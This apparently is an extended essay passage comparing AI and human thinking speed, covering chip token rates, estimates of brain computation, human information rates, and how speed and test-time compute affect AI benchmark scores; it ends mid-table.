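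The newest figure is Amazon's, for a system it has offered to a limited number of customers since December. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* says Ergo writes just over 400 tokens a second on Amazon's ordinary AI chip and up to 2,200 when an SRAM chip takes over the writing. The Cerebras result comes from *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026), published by My AI News, a minor news site. Cerebras's processors are the size of a dinner plate and also run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast service.

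Faster clocks explain little of these gains. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's new Jalapeño chip runs at 1.70 GHz, only a fifth faster than the A100 in Erdil's calculation. A group of 128 Jalapeño chips could in theory read a model with a trillion half-byte weights more than 2,000 times a second, but its actual speed is far lower.

Typical speeds are also far below the records. NVIDIA says the most popular AI tools for tasks such as programming run at about 60 tokens a second, close to Erdil's figure of 50. Operators have used much of the hardware improvement to run larger models and serve more people.

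### Comparison with speech and reading

People speak at about 150 words a minute in conversation. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so this is a little over 3 tokens a second. A tool that writes 60 tokens a second is about 18 times as fast as speech. Nvidia's system is about 1,000 times as fast, and the Taalas chip about 5,000 times.

The ratios are smaller for reading. Epoch AI puts human reading speed at 10 tokens a second, or 450 words a minute, which is generous. By that standard, Nvidia's system writes about 340 times as fast as a person reads.

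None of these ratios measures how much faster a machine thinks. Much of human thought never becomes words. Someone who recognises a face in half a second does a great deal of processing without words, and a scientist may think for a week before writing one sentence. A language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. At Nvidia's rate, a model takes 1.5 seconds to write 5,000 tokens, while a person might see the answer immediately.

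Words per second also does not measure quality, so output speed alone is a poor way to rank thinkers. Erdil points out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a model with fewer layers writes faster but usually worse, and that a program could produce random tokens at almost any speed. The Taalas chip is faster partly because it runs a model that was small even when Meta released it in 2024.

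A reply to the same post suggests comparing how long people and machines take on tasks that both can do. Its writer estimated that the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people on these. This is a better definition, but it gives no single number for a machine's speed. Erdil estimated that machines were about 20 times as fast as people at writing text and at least ten billion times as fast at multiplying large whole numbers.

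### How much further hardware could go

Today's rates depend on today's designs, so a defender of the clock-rate comparison can argue that other designs would come much closer to it. One such argument is that fast parts can make up for a clumsy method. In the half-second a brain takes for 100 neural steps, a chip at 1.41 GHz ticks about 700 million times. It could use 7 million ticks to imitate each neural step and still finish at the same time. This was roughly Turing's view of the surplus speed, and it helps to explain how engineers could match some human abilities without knowing how the brain achieves them. But a machine that uses up its extra speed this way has none left for thinking faster than a person.

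A bolder argument for the speed of electronic circuits relies on hardware built for one particular network, with a separate multiplier for every weight. An engineer who works on AI chips made this argument in reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He assumed that a person's 300-millisecond response to an event involves 187 layers of neurons, and that a chip could complete each layer in ten clock cycles. On those assumptions, a chip running at 6.25 GHz would respond a million times as fast as the person.

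Both assumptions about the chip are optimistic. The H100 runs at 1.755 GHz, and ten ticks is little time to add up a thousand products. With the H100's clock and 100 ticks a layer, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 28,000, still more than Yudkowsky and Soares claimed.

Chip area is one obstacle. The engineer calculated that a network with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. But weights can take up far less room. The Taalas chip has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or about seven per weight, which is far too few to give each weight its own multiplier. At that density, a trillion weights would fit on about 125 chips.

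SRAM takes up much more space. Tom's Hardware estimates that Nvidia's system needs about 62 chips to hold Gemma's 31 billion weights, and that a large model would need more than a thousand. Cerebras's processor already fills a whole wafer, the disc of silicon from which other companies cut many chips, so any extra memory on it would have to replace some of the circuits that calculate. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras plans to stack memory on top of the wafer instead.

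Distance also limits a circuit's speed. Erdil replied to the engineer that a device with a million billion multipliers, about one for each synapse in a brain, would cover about 2 square kilometres if they were packed as densely as on an H100. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole device could not tick much faster than 300,000 times a second. That is only 300 times the 1,000 steps a second the engineer assumed for the brain.

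The engineer answered that nobody would use a single clock. He would divide the device into thousands of chips, group them by layer and connect them with optical fibres. This helps, but signals still have to cross each layer in turn. Suppose there are 100 layers, each filling a square about 140 metres wide. Light crosses one square in about half a microsecond and all 100 in 47 microseconds. A brain takes half a second for 100 steps, so the device would be about 10,000 times as fast. At that size, distance alone would rule out a million-fold speed-up, but not the figure Yudkowsky and Soares gave.

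Stacking the circuits in three dimensions would shorten the distances, but it would also make the heat harder to remove. If every multiplier in this device worked on every tick and used as much power as one in an H100, the device would consume about 1.4 trillion watts, roughly two-fifths of the world's average electricity use. To run a single mind, each multiplier would need to work only once per pass through the layers. The device would then consume about 15 million watts if idle circuits used no power, although real ones do. Even at 15 million watts, it would use 750,000 times as much power as a brain to think 10,000 times as fast.

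In another reply, the writer argues that heat output favours the chip. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the chip is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, about 100,000 times as much as in a brain. The writer concludes that silicon could run the brain's computations at far higher power, and therefore far faster. However, this ratio includes the chip's volume but not its cooler's. If the chip and cooler together were 10 centimetres thick, the ratio would fall to about 1,000. Power density also measures only how much energy a device can use, so a chip that needs more energy than a brain for the same computation loses part of the advantage.

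## Capacity estimates: how much computing a brain does

Some writers measure "brain power" by throughput instead of serial speed. By this measure, a computer has more brain power than a brain if it does more computing each second. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The figures are so large that powers of ten are the convenient way to write them. 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by 15 zeros, or a million billion.

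Brains don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so nobody can count their FLOP directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do whatever a brain does, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you wouldn't learn whether a better design needs fewer. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another.

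### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses in the brain are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Average firing rates are far below the maximum rates that Wang and colleagues recorded, because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average. At 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith therefore uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

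The number of operations per spike is harder to settle. A computer can imitate a spike's effect on the next cell's voltage with one addition. With one spike a second and one operation per spike, the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. But the effect of a real spike also builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and synapses may do other things that matter. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations for all this, which gives

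low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

Older estimates were often too high because researchers assumed that neurons fire more often than they do. In 1998, Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming that each neuron fires 100 times a second. At one spike a second, his estimate would have been a hundred times smaller.

### Simulating whole neurons

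A computer that imitates a brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. It may have to do this at every time step, including the many steps when the neuron stays silent. The cost depends on how much detail the model of the neuron contains. These are Carlsmith's figures for 10¹¹ neurons:

| Model of one neuron | Cost per neuron | FLOP per second for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind AI programs use | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10¹³ |
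| Izhikevich's two-equation model of spiking | 13 FLOP every ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the ion channels | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| AI network trained to imitate a detailed simulation | 10 million FLOP every ms | 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10 billion FLOP every ms | 10²⁴ |

The highest figure is a hundred billion times the lowest, and neuroscientists don't agree on how to choose between them. Carlsmith thinks even the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are more detailed than necessary. In one study he cites, a much simpler model predicted the voltage of a detailed simulated neuron with over 90% accuracy. But that result is only as reliable as the detailed simulation, and nobody can yet record all the signals arriving at a living neuron to check it. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* is a reason to be cautious about both high and low estimates. The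 worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued for the high end in a 2015 blog post. He pointed out that dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs, can produce small spikes of their own. A single neuron therefore resembles a small convolutional network, a type of AI program that recognises images by passing filters over them. He estimated the cost of running such a network for each cell:

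1. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. He gave each of them a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 numbers, for the branches, the dendrites and five steps of time.
2. The cerebellum also has about 100 million Purkinje cells, with some 100,000 synapses each. He gave each of these a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 numbers.
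3. Adding the cost of passing signals between the cells, he arrived at about 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Dettmers calls this a lower bound because it leaves out learning, the proteins and genes that change how neurons respond, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He concludes that runaway machine intelligence is unlikely this century.

His figure depends on using convolution, which takes a lot of computation. He accepts that methods needing much less can reproduce the activity of real neurons, but rejects them because simulations built that way generally can't learn anything meaningful. However, AI networks made of very simple units do learn, so matching a brain's abilities may not require a separate network for every cell.

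Dettmers also argues that evolution, working with a limited food supply, would have removed any waste from the brain, and that engineers are unlikely to manage with much less computing. But a limited food supply selects for saving energy, not FLOP. A process that uses little energy in a cell may take a chip millions of operations to reproduce, and the chip may have an easier way to get the same result.

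Nearly all of his 10²¹ comes from the cerebellum, although he describes the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, as the main driver of intelligence. He thinks the cerebellum also contributes to non-verbal reasoning, but on his figures, the amount of computing a region does is a poor guide to how much it adds to intelligence.

### The retina, energy and communication

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to avoid the question of detail by starting from a job that engineers understood, the first stage of image processing, which the retina does. He estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ calculations a second to do the retina's job, and multiplied by about 100,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

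Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works much like the retina. It also depends on what counts as doing the retina's job. Some newer AI networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need at least 10 million FLOP per second for each cell. If each of the million output cells needed its own network, the retina would require 10¹³ FLOP per second, and Moravec's multiplication would give 10¹⁸ for the brain. Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence, and they may do far more arithmetic than the job needs.

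Physics limits how much computing a brain can do. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The true figure is probably much lower, because Laughlin and his colleagues estimated that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy. Dividing by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second, which is close to the range from counting synapses, though a bit is not the same as a FLOP. The limit also applies only to the brain's own operations, and a computer that used a less efficient method could need more.

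AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a benchmark that tests how fast a supercomputer can follow the links in a huge random network. In a brain, each spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer of November 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, just inside this range. The computers AI Impacts examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP per second. At that ratio, the brain's communication corresponds to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

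This method is a less independent check on the others than AI Impacts suggests. Like the synapse count, it starts by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rate, so an error in either number would affect both results. Only the conversion to FLOP is new, and it reflects how engineers had balanced arithmetic and communication in a few machines. The method also ignores any signalling inside neurons.

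After weighing these approaches, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match a brain, and saw less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

### How many brains a computer is worth

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the size of xAI's Colossus when it opened in 2024, does about 10²⁰ operations a second, or 10¹⁵ per chip. Dividing by the estimates for one brain gives:

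| Estimate for one brain | FLOP per second | Brains per H100 | Brains per 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 100 | 10 million |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100,000 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

Depending on the estimate of the brain's capacity, the same cluster can do as much computing as ten million brains or a tenth of one. Newer chips are several times faster and the largest clusters are now bigger, but even a hundredfold increase in computing would be small next to the 100-million-fold difference between the estimates.

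Memory is a tighter limit than computing speed. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. One H100 could therefore hold less than a thousandth of a brain, even though it matches a whole brain's computing speed on the central estimate. The cluster of 100,000 chips could store about 80 different brains, although copies of the same brain could share most of their memory, just as one copy of a language model's weights can serve many users.

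Forecasters still use conversions of this kind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, converts projected computing power into numbers of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s, though the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He notes that a raw count of operations needs interpretation and depends heavily on how much of the hardware is in use.

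### Machines that already had the capacity

Supercomputers did not match people soon after reaching the estimated throughput of a brain, which suggests that throughput alone is not enough for intelligence. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It was used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and nobody had a program that would let it hold an ordinary conversation. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku had reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, above the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, and it didn't think like a person either.

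A supporter of Dettmers's estimate could reply that neither machine came anywhere near the throughput of a brain. But today's language models make that reply difficult. At two operations per weight for each token, a model with 70 billion weights that writes 60 tokens a second uses

2 × 70 billion × 60 = 8.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second

This figure is slightly below the lowest estimate for a brain. With a trillion weights in use, it would be about 10¹⁴, still below the central estimate. Such models can't do everything a person can, but they write software and hold conversations, which Roadrunner never did despite its higher throughput. If a brain needs 10²¹, the smaller model does these things with about a hundred-millionth of a brain's capacity.

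Roadrunner lacked the algorithms, data and training that turn computing power into abilities. Training takes an especially large amount of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but needed 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could classify the picture in 10 microseconds, but training the network would take almost three hours. If a brain also does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same machine would need 30 years to repeat the computing behind 30 years of a person's experience.

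Throughput still matters, mainly because it makes learning practical. Dettmers points out that good ideas from the 1990s were useless until graphics chips could run them fast enough. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from about 5 million games against itself. At an hour a game, a person playing day and night would need about 570 years to play that many.

Raw FLOP can also overstate what a machine can do. Dettmers wrote that some of the top-ranked supercomputers of the time would have run deep-learning programs more slowly than a desktop computer, because their chips could not exchange data fast enough.

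### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour contains a tiny amount of information compared with any of these estimates. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Researchers measure the information rate of human behavior by counting the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, allowing for how predictable the actions are, and ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

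Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solved the cube blindfolded first studied it for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. The rates they list go up to about 50 bits a second and are highest for recognising objects, reading and speech, so 10 bits a second is only a rough average.

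The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits a second. Together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times the rate of behaviour. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about 2 bits a spike, carries roughly as much information as all of a person's behaviour.

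Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The eye and the visual cortex work on every part of an image at once, but people follow one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain this limit. One simulated circuit makes simple decisions with only 2,000 neurons, and the front part of the human cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't think many thoughts in parallel.

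Critics mostly dispute what the figure counts. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study...* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumes 14 groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions, measured 10 times a second:

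14 × log₂(10) × 10 = 465

This calculation treats every position as equally likely and every joint as independent, although a walking person's next position is highly predictable. Counting all the keys on a typist's keyboard as equally likely is the same mistake. The calculation therefore gives only a maximum, though the real figure for movement could still be well above 10.

The rate also depends on the level at which it is measured. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific...* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and 13 for the words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that all existing measurements come from people using a natural body on a fixed task. These measurements count only distinctions that change the outcome, so they don't establish how much information the brain handles while reaching a decision.

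In an early version of their paper, Zheng and Meister wrote that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since people have billions of neurons to spare and still can't follow two conversations at once.

A system with a low rate of output may still be doing a lot of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a 240-digit number, about 800 bits long, that mathematicians split into its two prime factors. The work would have taken a single 2.1 GHz processor core about 900 years. The rate also doesn't measure how good a decision is. A chess player who picks one of 32 possible moves produces at most 5 bits, whether the move wins or loses the game.

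## Tests of AI systems: what speed does to scores

Nobody has found a way to change a person's speed without changing anything else, but engineers can easily do this with an AI model by running the same program on faster hardware. This is a much cleaner test than a nicotine patch of whether speed alone improves thinking.

### One model at two speeds

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Ultrafast mode, a faster way to use GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a rate of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the Standard rate, which implies a Standard rate of about 54 tokens a second. The extra speed comes from Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. OpenAI also sells an intermediate service, Fast mode, which runs at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, according to *Fast mode for API Customers*.

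A company can easily make a model faster but worse by storing its weights with fewer digits, or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Cerebras (2026) says it did neither, and that the fast version has the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as the ordinary one.

Two tests by Cerebras support this, up to a point. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, describes them on the company's website:

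| Test | Compared with | Whole job faster by | Cerebras on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models | The same model at Standard speed | 5.6 times | "no quality degradation" |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions at the level of a PhD | Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic | 7.0 times | "comparable accuracy" |

The exam took 11 hours and 11 minutes with Ultrafast and 78 hours and 27 minutes with Fable 5. But the two runs used different models, each in its own maker's software, so speed was not the only difference. The GDPval comparison changes only the speed, so it is the relevant one here. However, Cerebras calls the tasks a "quality-matched" sample. If that means it included only tasks on which both versions did equally well, the equal quality is a result of the selection and isn't evidence about the effect of speed.

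All of this information comes from companies with something to sell, and OpenAI's announcement contains no test scores. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have published a comparison of Sol at its different speeds, and making one would be hard while only selected customers have access.

There is still good reason to believe the quality of the answers is the same. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and the text so far, not on how long the calculation took. Two kinds of chip may round numbers slightly differently, so a question can get a different answer on each, but there is no reason to expect the average score to rise or fall.

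When a test has a deadline, a faster model can score higher. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each question on a 20-question exam and would get 15 right with unlimited time. At 54 tokens a second, it takes about three minutes per question, so in half an hour it finishes nine and gets perhaps seven right. At 750 tokens a second, it finishes all 20 in under five minutes and gets 15 right, which is the most it would get at any speed.

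Gonthier's students lost some marks under a time limit because of the pressure. This example avoids that problem with experiments on people, because a model that has no information about the deadline writes exactly what it would have written without one.

Ultrafast is therefore a small, real example of premise 4, the claim that a machine could think the same thoughts in less time. It supports premise 5, the claim that such a machine would be more intelligent, only if somebody sets a deadline or uses the saved time for something.

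The time saved is also less than the 14-fold figure suggests. An AI system that does professional work has to open files and run programs as well as write, and a faster chip for the model doesn't speed up those steps. If *f* is the share of the original time that went on writing tokens, then

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ 14) = 5.6

and *f* is about 0.88. The other 12% ran at its old speed, and after the change it made up almost two-thirds of the total. Even infinitely fast writing would have made these jobs less than nine times as fast.

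How people use the saved time may matter more than any of these ratios. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast they can sometimes go through several rounds in a working day. If each round depends on the last, a team that ran five rounds a week might now run fifteen. The team would then learn more in a week even though the model is no cleverer. This bears on the third of the three questions about speed, whether it adds to what a system can achieve.

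### Output speed and scores across models

The equivalent of a correlational study would measure whether faster models score higher across a large number of models. Artificial Analysis reports speed and intelligence scores separately. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* lists the nine tests in version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. They include science questions, programming and work with long documents, and none of them measures speed.

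Artificial Analysis measures speed in two ways. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that arrive once the answer has started. The other measure divides the number of tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token. If a service waits 10 seconds and then delivers 500 tokens in 5 seconds, its speed is 100 tokens per second by the first measure and about 33 by the second. Rankings of models by speed can therefore change with the measure.

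The next table lists index scores reported by The Decoder alongside approximate speeds. The speeds for the two Claude models come from Er, who reports that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 in its Fast mode. The comparison is valid only if a faster service leaves a model's score unchanged.

| Service | Index score | Approximate tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
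| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 59 | 750 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode | 56 | 150 |

Speed varies 14-fold and the scores by four points, with no obvious relation between them. Four services are far too few to establish a correlation, but I doubt that a longer table would settle much. Sol appears in the table twice because a model can have a different speed on each service that runs it, whereas a person has one typical reaction time. The correlation would therefore depend on which of a model's speeds the researcher counted.

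Across models of very different sizes, the faster ones would probably score lower, the opposite of the pattern in humans, since small models such as the one on the Taalas chip usually write faster but worse.

How long a model takes over a whole task is a different matter:

time per task = tokens written ÷ tokens a second + time spent on other steps

OpenAI cites Artificial Analysis's index of programming ability, on which Sol at its highest effort setting scored 80, 2.8 points more than Fable 5, in less than half the time and with less than half as many tokens. On the rough speeds in the table, ordinary Sol writes no faster than Fable 5, so most of the time saved must have come from writing less. Weigard and colleagues found something similar in people, whose test scores were related to how well they separated relevant from irrelevant evidence and hardly at all to how fast they gathered it.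 A model that reaches the answer in fewer steps will look quick, but its speed results from being good at the task.

A company can also choose to give up some quality for speed. *The Sol Also Rises*, a 2026 newsletter article, argues that OpenAI probably designed Sol to fit Cerebras's chips, which have little memory for a large model. It calls this an enormous bet on the value of speed, and reports that early users found Sol persistent and reliable but less "natively intelligent" than Fable 5. The two models' scores differ by one index point. The claim about Sol's design is a guess based on the dates of contracts and training runs, and the claim about its intelligence rests on users' impressions.

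### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Chess provides an older and more dramatic case of a slow searcher beating a fast one. Stockfish, the leading conventional program of its day, judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned, and it made up for the crudeness of the rules by checking a huge number of positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero had a neural network, trained on games against itself, that picked out the moves worth considering. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, give these figures:

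| | Positions a second | Wins in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | 155 |
| Stockfish | 60,000,000 | 6 |

The other 839 games were draws. Ranking the programs by search speed would have put the losing program first, since it searched a thousand times faster.

AlphaZero almost certainly did more arithmetic per second than Stockfish, even though it searched fewer positions, because it ran on four of Google's AI chips and had to pass each position through a large network. A count of positions leaves out the work done on each one, much as a clock speed leaves out how little a chip does in each tick.

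DeepMind also ran matches in which Stockfish had more time than AlphaZero. AlphaZero was still ahead when Stockfish had ten times as long, and Stockfish began to outscore it only at around thirty times. At that point Stockfish was examining about 30,000 positions for each one of AlphaZero's. Speed could make up for poorer evaluation of positions, then, but only when the difference in speed was very large. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the program. It then checked fewer positions each second but played considerably better.

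### Turning time into better answers

AlphaZero, Stockfish and most language models perform better with more time. *Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The usual way to increase it is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before its answer. Speed can therefore improve answers, since a model that writes 14 times as fast can write 14 times as much reasoning in the same time.

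Many services let the user choose how much effort the model makes. Dubach (2026), in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, compares the settings for Sol. Moving from "high" to "extra-high" adds two points on the Artificial Analysis index and raises the cost of each task by about 47%. Moving from "high" to "max" adds four points and more than doubles the cost. If cost is a fair guide to the amount of computation, the first step gives

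2 ÷ log₂(1.47) = 3.6 points for each doubling

and the step to "max" gives less than 4. The gain for each doubling may therefore be holding up over this short range. The gain for each extra dollar is falling all the same, because every doubling costs twice as much as the one before. At 3.6 points a doubling, 10 more points would take about 7 times the computation, and 20 more points about 47 times.

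OpenAI had published a curve of this shape in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. Each doubling of test-time compute raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly the same amount.

Dubach says that Sol takes about 146 seconds to start writing at the "max" setting in Standard mode, and he uses "high" for interactive work partly to avoid this wait. If Ultrafast cut the wait by its full factor of 14, it would be about 10 seconds. The extra speed would then let people who won't wait 146 seconds use "max" and get better answers, although patient users can already get the same answers in Standard mode.

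A 14-fold speedup is 3.8 doublings, so on the figures above it might add 14 points if the user waited as long as before. But no setting offers that much extra reasoning, and the gains don't continue indefinitely.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a cruder method in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. Its accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The improvement levelled off after about six interruptions, and a model never allowed to stop tended to repeat itself.

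Another method is to make many separate attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model try to fix real software faults. With one attempt at each it fixed 15.9% of them, and with 250 attempts at least one attempt succeeded for 56%. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of yielding to each attempt, the chance of failing 250 times would be

(1 − 0.159)²⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁹

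and the model would have fixed practically all of them. Instead, 44% of the faults survived every attempt. Most of those were presumably beyond the model, or so nearly beyond it that a great deal more computing would be needed.

The 250 attempts don't depend on one another, so 250 slow machines could make them at the same time. This requires throughput rather than the serial speed that a long chain of reasoning needs. The successful attempt also has to be identified. Tests can do this for software, but for problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer gave no further improvement beyond a few hundred attempts.

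*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared giving a model extra time with using a larger model. On questions that a small model could sometimes answer, giving it more computation per question could let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest questions, extra time hardly helped, and the computation was better used on a larger, better-trained model. Extra time therefore helped mainly when the model already had some chance of success. This is close to Vinge's doubt that a dog's mind would reach human insight if it ran faster.

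### When longer reasoning hurts

Sometimes a model does worse when it reasons for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, the model must say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the question also includes an irrelevant probability that one of them is a particular variety. When allowed to reason for longer, some Claude models became more likely to work the irrelevant number into their answer. Some of OpenAI's models resisted such distractions but were misled when a question resembled a famous problem.

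The tasks show that more thinking can make results worse. They were designed to cause this problem, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

In ordinary use, a model's long answers are more often wrong than its short ones, but this is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard questions lead to longer reasoning. Jensen found the same pattern in people solving Raven's puzzles. In *Don't Overthink it*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) controlled for how hard the questions were by having models answer the same question many times. The shortest chain of reasoning was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest.

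I think this reflects how reasoning goes wrong. An attempt that starts well can finish early, while one that takes a false turn has to backtrack or carries on in the wrong direction. Cutting every attempt short would not fix the bad ones. The length of a successful attempt is partly a result of how well the reasoning went, and the same could be true of a person's quick answer.

### Reasoning length and human response times

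De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave both the same problems, from seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and visual puzzles. They timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens.

Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within types of task and between them. Arithmetic was among the tasks that took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares took the most of both.

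Counting tokens was a sensible choice because time in seconds would have depended on the chips, but it limits what can be concluded about speed. A model that ran ten times as fast would write the same number of tokens and fit the human data equally well. The similarity is in how much work each problem needs compared with the others. This gives only modest support to premise 3, that a machine could go through steps equivalent to a person's, because a machine and a person could both need more work on the same problems while going through different steps.

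### Speed as part of an AGI score

So far, speed has affected scores only through deadlines or extra reasoning, but test designers can also choose to score it directly. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a loose term for AI with the broad abilities of a person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make it precise by scoring AI systems on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure, with a well-educated adult as the standard. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and settled on ten broad abilities, including speed, each worth 10% of the score.

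The 10% for speed is divided into ten narrow abilities at 1% each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got the same marks on all of them:

| Ability | Example of a task | Mark for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | 0 |
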